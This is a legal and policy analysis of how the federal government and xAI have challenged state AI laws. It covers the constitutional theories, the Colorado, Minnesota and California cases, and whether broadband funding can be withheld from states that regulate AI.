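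In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected this extraterritoriality argument, and even the dissenters agreed with that. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the older cases behind the argument had involved states favoring their own businesses. He distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. A Colorado law that governed a Texas developer's sale to a Texas hospital would be vulnerable, but a law about decisions that affect Coloradans looks much more like the pork law.

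The other route is a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A court may strike down an evenhanded state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this too, but only 5 to 4, and the majority disagreed on why. Gorsuch and two colleagues thought judges had no way to weigh money against animal welfare. The other two justices in the majority would have kept the balancing test, but found that the producers had not alleged a large enough burden. Five justices, including one who voted against the producers, thought the burden was substantial. A strong challenge to an AI law would therefore include figures for the cost of retraining a model nationwide and be aimed at a law whose benefits the state could not demonstrate.

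Bullock thinks a challenge to the best-known state AI laws would still fail. In *Pike*, Arizona tried to make a grower pack its cantaloupes in the state, only to protect and enhance the reputation of local growers, and the Court noted that the law was not a safety measure. To strike down New York's RAISE Act, a judge would have to overrule the legislature's opinion that the act makes people safer. Some laws are also less of a burden than people suggest when they talk about fifty regimes. A developer can publish one safety protocol for several states, and can sometimes filter a chatbot's answers by the user's location without retraining anything.

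Even when states win these cases, the litigation can delay enforcement. In August 2026, after a five-day trial, a federal judge upheld Oregon's packaging-recycling law against a dormant Commerce Clause challenge, according to the law blog Gravel2Gavel. But since February, an injunction had protected members of the trade group that sued.

The United States can probably bring a dormant Commerce Clause claim itself, as it did in the climate suits described in Georgetown Law's *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes*. Its position is a little awkward because the doctrine protects trade that Congress has left alone, and the Constitution gives Congress the power over that trade. A state can fairly ask why the president should act for Congress when Congress has not acted.

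### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people express a message. xAI argued that Colorado would force it to redesign or retrain its chatbot, Grok, until the answers fit the state's view of fairness. Disclosure laws raise a related objection because they make a developer write something it might prefer not to. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked New Mexico from requiring a warning symbol on products that contain PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, because the state had not shown a reasonable fit between the label and its aims.

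Defenders of the AI laws can reply that states have long required factual, uncontroversial statements about products. A developer's account of how it tests for dangerous capabilities is closer to a nutrition label than to an opinion on hate speech. Software that scores job applicants is even harder to treat as speech, because the state is regulating a hiring decision. The First Amendment argument is strongest against laws that regulate what a chatbot tells the public.

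Companies will mostly have to make that argument themselves. The department can help with a statement of interest, a brief in which the United States gives a court its view without becoming a party. It has also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

### Equal protection

In the Colorado case, the department argued that the act compelled discrimination. Because the act covered differences in impact between groups, the department said, a company could face liability on "statistics alone" and would protect itself by adjusting its model according to race or sex. Places in hiring and admissions are limited, so such an adjustment would deliberately disfavor some applicants. Judges may well be open to this argument, because the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard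 and the University of North Carolina in 2023.

The same reasoning would also invalidate much of federal civil rights law. Since 1971, employers have been liable for hiring tests that screen out one group without a business reason, and Congress wrote that rule into statute in 1991. An employer can often comply without classifying anyone, for example by dropping a question that doesn't predict job performance. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the Court would eventually have to decide whether such rules violate equal protection, and a challenge to a state AI law is one way that question could reach it.

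The department had a stronger case against the act's exemption for AI systems that a company uses "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Colorado could answer that it had only declined to punish such programs, which federal law still governs. But in 1967 the Supreme Court struck down a California constitutional amendment that protected property owners' freedom to discriminate, even though the amendment did not require anyone to discriminate.

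This ground gives the department its clearest right to be in court, but it applies only to laws about bias, so it doesn't cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The climate and tuition suits

The Trump administration had already tried this approach on climate policy. On 8 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14260, directing the attorney general to identify state laws that burden American energy and act against them. The Justice Department sued four states within about three weeks, and a fifth the following year.

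| State | Federal suit | What the department wanted to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 30 April 2025 | A planned suit against fossil fuel companies | Judge dismissed it, 24 January 2026 |
| Hawaii | 30 April 2025 | A planned suit against fossil fuel companies | Judge dismissed it, 15 April 2026 |
| New York | 1 May 2025 | A law charging fossil fuel companies for climate costs | United States won, 23 September 2026; New York appealed |
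| Vermont | 1 May 2025 | A similar law | Judge heard arguments, 30 March 2026 |
| Minnesota | 4 May 2026 | A pending suit against oil and gas companies | No ruling when Jones Day wrote in June 2026 |

The department lost in Michigan and Hawaii for lack of standing. It had sued Hawaii a day before the state sued the oil companies, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found in its *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) that the government's injury depended on guesses about what Hawaii would claim, whether it would win, how the companies would react and whether that reaction would hurt federal interests. The judge also noted that the department was not challenging any law passed by Hawaii's legislature, but offered it a chance to amend its complaint. In Michigan, the department argued that a sovereign does not have to meet the usual rules about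 when a dispute is ready for a court, but the judge found no binding authority for that exemption, according to the running case summary *United States v. State of Michigan* (Shuchart, Petrillo et al., 2025).

A suit over an AI law would look more like the New York case, because the department would be challenging an existing statute. New York wanted to collect $75 billion from coal, oil and gas producers for their emissions between 2000 and 2024. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge ruled against the state in a separate case brought by 22 other states and industry groups, which the United States only supported, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026). Three weeks later Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled for the United States in its own suit and permanently barred enforcement of the law. To do so, he had to accept that the United States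 had standing.

Both judges relied on the Clean Air Act, a long federal statute covering the emissions New York was charging for. The department has no comparable statute for AI. Castel's other ground may be more useful to it. *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback* (Jones, 2026) reports that he also found New York had intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs, which supports the foreign-affairs argument for preempting state AI laws. But New York was billing companies for emissions all over the world, while SB 53 only requires developers to publish and follow their own protocols.

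The tuition suits have moved faster. A 1996 federal law bars states from giving unauthorized immigrants a college benefit based on residence unless every U.S. citizen is eligible for it regardless of residence. The department says that state laws offering these students in-state tuition violate the 1996 law. By September 2026 its suits had targeted more than two dozen state laws, according to Law360's *DOJ Sues DC, 3 More States Over Immigrant In-State Tuition*. In July a federal judge blocked the Illinois laws. *Judge blocks Illinois laws giving illegal immigrants in-state tuition* (Schroppe, 2026) described the ruling as a win for Trump over Governor JB Pritzker.

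States have a serious defense. Many base the lower tuition rate on attendance at a local high school, so citizens who have since moved away can claim it too, and California's highest court accepted that reading in 2010. New Jersey has asked a judge to dismiss the case against it, arguing that the administration "seeks to exercise powers it does not possess". In the tuition cases, though, the department can cite a sentence Congress wrote on the subject, and it has no such sentence for AI.

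### Settling with a willing state

Texas had offered in-state tuition to some unauthorized immigrants since 2001. The legislature ended its session on 2 June 2025 without passing a repeal, and two days later the Justice Department sued over the law. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, joined the department in asking for a judgment against it, and Judge Reed O'Connor signed one the same day.

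Lawyers call the result a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have agreed on. Nobody in the Texas case made the argument about high schools that had succeeded in California. Students who stood to lose the lower rate had to ask afterwards for permission to defend the law. Nebraska's law ended in a similar way in June 2026, when a judge approved an agreement between the state and the department (The College Fix, *Federal judge ends in-state tuition for Nebraska's illegal immigrants*, 2026).

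If the state is willing, no party disputes the cause of action or the merits. The judge must still check standing, because the parties cannot agree to give a federal court power it lacks, and should have a plausible violation of federal law on which to base the judgment. In Texas, that was a violation of the 1996 statute. For an AI law, the two sides would have to rely on something like the dormant Commerce Clause or equal protection, and a sympathetic judge might accept either one when nobody argues against it.

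Finding a state willing to settle is harder. In most states an elected attorney general controls the litigation and would have to want the law gone. The laws that federal officials have criticized most come from Colorado, California, New York and Illinois, which all had Democratic attorneys general when Trump signed the December 2025 order. A governor's doubts are not enough. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed the 2024 act with reservations, but the defendant was the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, could settle a case over his state's 2025 AI law, but he has little reason to, because fellow Republicans wrote it and left its enforcement to him.

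A law's age also matters. The Texas tuition law was 24 years old, and the state's politics had turned against it. Most AI laws are so recent that the people who passed them are still in office. The state most likely to agree to a judgment against its own AI law is therefore one whose attorney general's office changes parties soon after the legislature passes the law. Virginia came close to this pattern at the end of December 2025, when its outgoing Republican attorney general, Jason Miyares, agreed to a judgment against the state's tuition law a few weeks before a Democrat replaced him.

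A state attorney general who dislikes an AI law can also decline to enforce it. A judgment against the law has the advantage of binding the next attorney general too, unless a court agrees to reopen it.

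## What happened in the first court cases over state AI laws?

By early December 2026, no court had struck down a state AI law on a theory drawn from the December 2025 order. Elon Musk's company xAI brought the three cases that tested such laws most directly. It sued California over a disclosure law in December 2025, Colorado over its AI Act in April 2026, and Minnesota over a ban on fake nude images in July 2026. The Justice Department joined the Colorado case as a party, filed a brief in the Minnesota case, and appears to have stayed out of the California case.

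Most of the disputes have been over preliminary injunctions, court orders that stop a state from enforcing a law while the lawsuit continues. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win and that without the order it would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the public interest and the harm an injunction would do to the state. A judge who refuses an injunction has therefore not ruled that the law is constitutional.

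| State law | xAI's objections | Federal role | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness, equal protection | Party to the case, on equal protection only | Legislature replaced the act; case on hold; state may not enforce |
| Minnesota's "nudification" ban | Free speech | Statement of interest | Enforcement on hold during xAI's appeal |
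| California's training-data law, AB 2013 | Free speech, trade secrets, vagueness | None known | In force; appeal undecided |

### Colorado agrees to wait

Colorado's act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Phil Weiser, the state attorney general, did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. In a short order, which appears in the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, he found that the department had met the Civil Rights Act's conditions for joining, without needing to consider the merits of its argument.

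The department's complaint has two counts, both under the Equal Protection Clause. In the first, the department claimed that Colorado was compelling discrimination. It objected that companies would have to monitor their AI's results and correct differences between groups before any judge had found anything unlawful, which would push them into "demographic-conscious use of AI".

In the second count, the department claimed that Colorado was authorizing discrimination because the act exempted some systems meant to increase diversity. The Justice Department (2026) told the press that this was a carveout for discriminatory algorithms. The exemption was narrower than that suggests, covering systems whose sole purpose was "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity, as quoted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues,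 2026). Software that advertises a job to more women would qualify, but software that scores women higher than men for the same job probably wouldn't. The department could still object that a company can widen a pool by showing an advertisement to some races and not others.

The department did not argue in either count that a federal statute, a federal regulation or the December 2025 order preempted Colorado's act. It did cite the administration's AI policy, as Barnes & Thornburg pointed out, but only as background, not as a legal ground. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the department also did not argue that the act burdens interstate commerce, the first ground the order lists for the AI Litigation Task Force. Part of the reason for these omissions is that the department's guaranteed right to join the case depended on an equal protection dispute.

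On the day the department joined, all three sides asked the court to suspend the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April and barred Weiser from opening any investigation or enforcement action under the act for the time being. He did not rule on whether the act was constitutional, although some reports presented the order as a ruling against it. He was granting a request that the state itself had made, and his reasons included sparing everyone the cost of litigating over a law that might soon change.

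The terms still favored companies. The bar covers violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI had not yet filed. Under that wording, Weiser could not later penalize conduct from the waiting period, even if the state won. The bar also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. Cooper and colleagues described it as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI, but Chung's text isn't limited to one company.

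### The rewrite

Colorado legislators replaced the act with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, less than three weeks after the federal filing. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Supporters of the December 2025 order can reasonably cite Colorado as a state that gave way, though the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit caused the change.

Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes to Colorado's AI act since he signed it in 2024. In March 2026, before xAI sued, he released a framework that replaced the act's bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with notices to the public. His office said that both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that legislators were already negotiating the details in late April. Brianna Titone, a state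 representative who had co-sponsored the 2024 act, predicted then that a rewrite would pass before the act took effect, and considered a bill in the last days of a session normal for Colorado.

Chung's order had also made rewriting the act much less urgent. With enforcement suspended, legislators could have kept the old act and waited for the court. They rewrote it anyway, which suggests that enough of them wanted a different law.

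Federal pressure may have mattered earlier. The December 2025 order named Colorado's act and threatened broadband funding for states with similar laws, and Polis's framework came out three months later. Legislators had tried to amend the act before but had agreed only to delay it. The order, xAI's suit and the approach of 30 June may all have helped break that deadlock in 2026. I think federal pressure probably sped up the rewrite, while its content came mostly from a two-year debate within Colorado. Nobody has produced evidence that would settle the question, such as legislators saying the lawsuit influenced their votes.

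Colorado is still in the case even though it replaced the act. xAI must file its request for an injunction, with a new complaint if needed, within 28 days after the state adopts final rules to implement the law. Bloomberg Government read the order as also starting the 28-day period when legislators passed a replacement, but the docket shows no such filing in June. As of 16 November, its only entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October.

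Unless the court rules first, Colorado will begin 2027 with a new law that its attorney general may not enforce. None of the parties has much reason to hurry. xAI faces no penalties, Weiser avoids a possible defeat, and the Justice Department has seen Colorado stop enforcing its AI law. Weiser's office also influences the timing, because xAI's deadline depends on the rules. Cooper and colleagues wrote that he had reservations about the 2024 act, and after the federal filing they thought he might choose not to enforce it.

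The federal complaint challenges an act that Colorado has replaced. The department would have to show that the replacement, SB 26-189, has the same faults, which is harder with a law based on notice requirements. If xAI dropped its equal protection claim, the department could lose its basis for entering the case.

### Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

Minnesota's law makes owners of websites, apps and software liable if their products let users "nudify" a photo, meaning turn a picture of an identifiable person into a realistic image of an intimate body part the original did not show. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation. Legislators passed the law 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The office also cited an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about three million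 sexualized images in the eleven days after it gained a new editing feature, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

xAI said it didn't contest the state's interest in stopping people from distributing such images without consent. Its objection was to the law's breadth. As Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*, reported, the law has no exception for people who consent, or even for people who make images of themselves, and no protection for a company that tries in good faith to block abuse. Texas, by contrast, makes an owner liable only if the owner knew that the person had not consented or failed to remove the image promptly after a complaint.

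On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest that took no position on whether the judge should grant an injunction. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, the department's main argument compared Minnesota's law with federal statutes such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images that a victim reports. Federal law applies only to people who act knowingly, and it exempts matters of public concern. The department gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law would not cover but Minnesota's might.

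The department then turned to policy. It cited Trump's executive orders and warned that "States must be careful not to impose excessive measures" that hold back the country's economy and security. This was not very close to a preemption argument, and nothing else in the filing came closer. A state law does not conflict with a federal one just because it goes further. A company can obey both by blocking the images and removing, within 48 hours, any that get through. To show preemption, the department would need evidence that Congress meant the federal limits to be the strictest that any government could impose.

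Judge Donovan Frank had already refused on 31 July to block the law before it took effect the next day. xAI had waited nearly three months after Minnesota enacted the law before asking him to block it, and Frank took the delay as a sign that the harm was not immediate. At a hearing on 19 August, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, said the state could fix its law by focusing on consent and distribution. Janine Kimble, representing Minnesota, replied that xAI's rules for users work only after someone has made an image and someone else has found it.

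Frank denied the preliminary injunction on 4 September, again for lack of irreparable harm, and found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reported that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by then, and that Frank took those changes into account. He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, so the state won without a ruling on free speech. A federal brief had focused on the law's breadth, which had little bearing on a decision about xAI's delay.

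The state's win lasted four weeks. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

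Judges usually grant such a pause only when they think the appeal has a good chance, so the order is a bad sign for the law. The First Amendment is the most likely explanation, since it was the basis of xAI's suit and the Supreme Court has said since 1976 that even a brief loss of free speech counts as irreparable harm. But the same appeals court had been strict about delay in February, when it let Minnesota keep enforcing a ban on election deepfakes because a legislator had waited sixteen months to seek an injunction (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). The judges may have thought that a three-month delay was not too long. Nothing in the October order shows that the federal statement of interest influenced them.

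### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, eighteen days after Trump signed the December 2025 order, but based its claims on the Constitution. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow.

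Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction in early March. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but the company had to show that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal faulted xAI for offering "generalizations and hypotheticals" about how the industry develops models. To prove it has a valuable secret, a company has to say something specific about it, which is awkward in a public lawsuit, although courts can seal such evidence.

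xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. California defended the law there in July as serving an important public interest in transparency, and the Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief on the state's side. That is a useful reminder that free speech advocates do not all see disclosure laws as censorship. xAI asked the court again on 18 November to reverse Bernal, and ten days later it had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

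This appeal probably matters more than the other two cases for the frontier-model laws that the White House dislikes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also make developers publish information about their models. If the Ninth Circuit decides that a state can't compel a summary of training data, developers could use much of the same reasoning against SB 53. California would have a stronger defense in that case, because SB 53 is about safety and lets developers redact trade secrets. A ruling for California would make a free speech challenge to SB 53 considerably harder. The December 2025 order specifically criticizes state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, so it's odd that the Justice Department does not seem to have filed anything in the case.

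### The task force's record

As of early December 2026, the department had not brought its own suit against a state over an AI law, and its only court filings against such laws appear to be the Colorado intervention and the Minnesota statement. The department's announcement of the Colorado intervention quoted the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and did not mention the task force. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed the Minnesota statement. Members of the task force may have worked on both filings, but the public record doesn't show that they did.

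That is little activity for a unit whose only job since January has been to challenge these laws. The department moved much faster against state climate policies. The missing Commerce list and the lack of a federal AI statute to enforce probably each account for part of the difference. Joining or supporting a company's lawsuit also spares the department from proving its own standing from scratch, and a loss by the company does the department little harm.

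The drawback of entering companies' lawsuits is that the companies choose which state laws to challenge. Both federal filings helped xAI, and All Rise News questioned why the department was entering the Minnesota dispute on behalf of Trump's biggest donor. The order provides a less personal explanation, because it told the department to oppose laws like Colorado's months before xAI sued there. That explanation fits Minnesota less well, because the White House has said it does not want to preempt state child-safety laws, and Minnesota defends its ban partly as a measure against sexual images of children.

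A court has held that federal law preempts a state AI law, but the ruling came before the order and relied on a statute. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down AB 2655, a California law that made large platforms block or label deceptive election deepfakes. The decision was based on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). Section 230 bars liability under any state law inconsistent with it. Cahill Gordon & Reindel (2026), a law firm defending the result on appeal, argued for both express and conflict preemption on that basis.

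Section 230 will not help much against SB 53 or Colorado's law, which regulate what developers and employers do themselves. Minnesota's ban is a closer case, because it holds a company liable for images that users request. But a state can argue that Grok makes the image and the user only asks for it. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it creates.

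## Can Washington withhold broadband money from states with AI laws?

Washington probably cannot withhold broadband money from states with AI laws unless Congress passes a clearer law than the one that created the BEAD program in 2021. The legal answer has mattered less than one might expect because, in late September 2026, states with and without AI laws were all still waiting for guidance on the non-deployment funds.

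Using federal money to influence state laws appeals to the White House because the Constitution doesn't allow the federal government to order states to enact, repeal or enforce laws. The Supreme Court relied on this anti-commandeering rule in 2018 to strike down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Paying a state to change its law is different because the state can refuse the money.

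### What the Supreme Court requires of a condition

The leading case on funding conditions is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). In 1984 Congress told the secretary of transportation to withhold 5 percent of certain highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost 7 to 2. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a funding condition must serve the general welfare, give states clear notice, relate to the federal interest in the program and not violate another part of the Constitution. He added that financial pressure could become compulsion, but he thought withholding 5 percent of highway money fell far short of that.

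The Court has never struck down a funding condition for having too little to do with the program. Rehnquist accepted that drinking ages were related to highways because young people were driving to neighboring states to drink. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, thought Congress could set conditions on how states build federally funded highways but not on who may buy alcohol.

The rule that states must have notice of grant conditions comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). A federal grant law listed rights of people with developmental disabilities, including treatment in the least restrictive setting. A resident of a Pennsylvania institution argued that the state had to respect those rights because it took the money. The Court compared a grant to a contract, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms, so Congress must impose conditions "unambiguously".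 The Court read the list of rights as a statement of hopes rather than a binding condition.

The Court first found a condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act required states to open Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to many more adults. A state that declined could lose all its existing federal Medicaid money, more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head". He also objected that Congress was using money for an old program to push states into what was in effect a new one.

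### Conditions that Congress did not write

In those three cases, the disputed terms were in a statute. The December 2025 order directs an agency to add its own term. The closest precedents for that are the fights over "sanctuary" cities, which limit their help to federal immigration officers.

In 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions added three terms to a police grant program that distributes money by a formula based on population and violent crime. To get the money, a city or state had to let immigration agents into its jails, warn them before it released certain immigrants, and certify that it obeyed a federal law on sharing immigration information. Between 2018 and 2020 the federal appeals courts for the First, Third, Seventh and Ninth Circuits ruled against the terms. The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago's case, wrote that "the power of the purse rests with Congress". The courts found that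 Congress had told the attorney general to apply a formula and let him require some paperwork, but had not given him a general power to add policy demands.

The Second Circuit upheld all three terms in February 2020. It cited a provision requiring applicants to certify compliance with "all other applicable Federal laws", and others that let the attorney general require information and coordination. The judges disagreed about how much power general words in a grant statute give an agency, and the Supreme Court never resolved the question. The Biden administration dropped the terms, and the parties withdrew their appeals in 2021.

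Trump's second administration attached immigration conditions to more grant programs. In 2025 the Transportation Department required states to cooperate with immigration enforcement to receive its grants, and Chief Judge John McConnell in Rhode Island blocked that requirement for the 20 states that sued. In September 2025 Judge William Smith, of the same court, ruled against similar terms on Homeland Security grants, including disaster money, partly because the department had put the same terms on its grants regardless of their purpose.

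The administration has won when its grant conditions added little to existing law. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit set aside an injunction against two of Trump's orders on diversity programs. One order required grant recipients to certify that they ran no diversity programs that violated federal anti-discrimination law, and the judges saw nothing unconstitutional in asking people to confirm that they obey existing law. A condition on AI would be harder to defend on this ground, because no federal law bars states from regulating AI.

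### How about $21 billion came to be left over

BEAD pays to connect homes and businesses without good internet service. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, had to divide the money by a formula. Each state received $100 million plus a share based on how many of the country's unconnected locations it had, with a portion reserved for places where building costs more.

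Under Biden, the NTIA preferred fiber-optic cable and attached labor, climate and pricing requirements. By early 2025 it had approved the final plans of Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada. In June 2025, under the Trump administration's "Benefit of the Bargain" reforms, the NTIA threw out those approvals and made every state choose its projects again under rules that favored the cheapest bid. Satellite and fixed wireless companies could now compete with fiber on equal terms, and they often bid far less. The agency also withdrew its approval of states' plans to spend money on things like digital skills classes and devices. *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) explains that the money these changes freed became the leftover pool.

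Congress had already allocated the money in the pool to particular states, and nothing in the formula takes away a state's allocation because its projects turned out to be cheap. Supporters of the order can still fairly say that the pool exists only because the administration spent less.

### Does the broadband statute allow an AI condition?

The December 2025 order relies on subsections (e) and (f) of 47 U.S.C. 1702, *Grants for broadband deployment*. Under subsection (e), the NTIA must decide whether "the use of funds proposed" by a state is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the act and fits the uses listed in subsection (f). Those uses are building networks, connecting places such as schools and libraries, mapping and planning, wiring apartment buildings, helping people get online, and anything else the agency finds necessary for the program's goals. If a state's final proposal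 meets these requirements, the agency "shall make available" the rest of the state's allocation.

None of this mentions AI, so the order has to connect AI to broadband funding. It directs the NTIA to explain how "a fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD-funded networks and the growth of AI applications that need fast connections. The theory is that people buy better internet service partly to use AI, so a state that holds AI back weakens the business case for the networks.

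This argument is weak as a reading of the statute, though there is probably some truth in it as economics. Subsection (e) concerns how a state will use the money. A plan to lend laptops to retirees in rural Colorado is no less useful because Colorado also regulates hiring software. McGrail, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and a former Commerce Department adviser, adds that the argument has no natural limit. By the same logic, the NTIA could withhold broadband money from states that restrict cryptocurrency, since blockchain applications use the internet too.

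The statute's rules on unspent money support the same conclusion. If the NTIA does not approve a state's proposal by the deadline, the state's cities and counties may apply in its place. If they fail too, the money goes to other states by formula. The agency can also take money back from a state for wasteful or fraudulent spending, poor performance or breaking the statute's rules on how to distribute the funds, but the statute does not list having an unwelcome law on another subject as a reason.

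The administration's best argument concerns the last permitted use, which covers purchases outside the other five categories, such as equipment for farmers. The NTIA must first find such a purchase necessary, and courts may be slow to second-guess that judgment. Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, told Broadband Breakfast (*Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2025) that the law gives the agency's head a lot of leeway and that a challenge on this ground could be difficult. The agency has less leeway over programs that help people get online, because Congress listed those itself.

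If a judge found the statute unclear, the *Pennhurst* rule would favor the states. A state that read the BEAD law in 2021 could not have known that a chatbot law might cost it money. The NTIA could announce the condition before states accept the leftover funds, which would give them notice in the everyday sense. But McGrail argues that an agency's announcement counts only if Congress clearly authorized the agency to make it, so whether the notice is valid depends on whether the NTIA had that authority.

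*Dole* requires so little connection between a funding condition and the program's purpose that the administration might well win on this point. Conway called the connection the most interesting legal question and thought the order's language about networks was an attempt to answer it.

### How much a state stands to lose

West Virginia is among the states with the most at stake. Its BEAD allocation was about $1.2 billion, and the NTIA approved network projects worth roughly half of that. McGrail estimates the remainder at some $570 million, or about 2.8 percent of the state's $20.4 billion budget. That is a lot of money for West Virginia, but a far smaller share of its budget than the one that troubled the Court in the Medicaid case, and the state would lose it only once.

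California has much less at risk relative to its budget. Its allocation was $1.8 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California BEAD Plan Delayed Again* (2025), and Fierce Network (2026) reported that the NTIA approved $1.42 billion. The remaining $400 million or so is about 0.1% of the roughly $321 billion the state budgeted for 2025–26.

| Money at stake | Share of the state's budget | Result in court |
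|---|---|---|
| South Dakota's highway money (*Dole*) | Under 0.5 percent | Condition upheld |
| California's leftover BEAD money | About 0.1 percent | No ruling |
| West Virginia's leftover BEAD money | About 2.8 percent | No ruling |
| A typical state's Medicaid money (*NFIB*) | Over 10 percent | Condition struck down |

So most of the states with the most to lose are ones whose laws the White House has not criticized. A threat that matters little to California could still persuade a poorer, more rural state not to pass an AI law. Louisiana legislators, for example, shelved AI bills in 2026 while the money was in doubt.

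States could also make an argument from *NFIB* that does not depend on how much money is at stake. Roberts was more suspicious of conditions that do not govern how a state uses the money, because they are meant to push the state into a separate policy. A condition on state AI laws would do the same, since it would not govern how the state spends its broadband money.

### Would a court get to decide?

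A state with the better legal argument might still have trouble getting a court to rule on it. Congress exempted the NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. Challenges must go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must affirm a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct.

States can reply that these limits on review cover only decisions "under this section", and that a decision the section does not authorize falls outside them. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), which stressed how rarely courts may review an agency outside the procedure Congress set up. States could also bring a constitutional claim, since judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring those. But the federal appeals court in Washington is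 wary of statutory complaints relabeled as constitutional ones, and in August 2025 it rejected such a claim from aid groups whose foreign-aid money the administration had withheld. States would do better to rely on the limits on spending conditions, above all the requirement of clear notice.

A state's challenge to section 5 would probably also fail if brought before the NTIA applies it, because the section makes states ineligible only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The Ninth Circuit held in 2018 that similar words did not save Trump's first order against sanctuary cities, because the rest of the order plainly threatened their grants. But BEAD cases go to Washington, where the D.C. Circuit gave such words more weight in 2002 and upheld an order by President George W. Bush on labor agreements in federally funded construction.

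Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, saw a "material chance" that states could win in court, but thought they might accept the terms instead to get their money sooner. He expected them to lobby for a narrow definition of "onerous" laws.

### What Commerce has done

Commerce had not published its list of onerous laws by late June and does not appear to have done so since, although at least one online reference page dates the list to March. Without the list, the funding condition has no states to apply to.

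Officials have kept promising the money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in February that it would go to the states, not back to the Treasury, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'*. In June, Arielle Roth, who heads the NTIA, told a House subcommittee to expect guidance "this summer".

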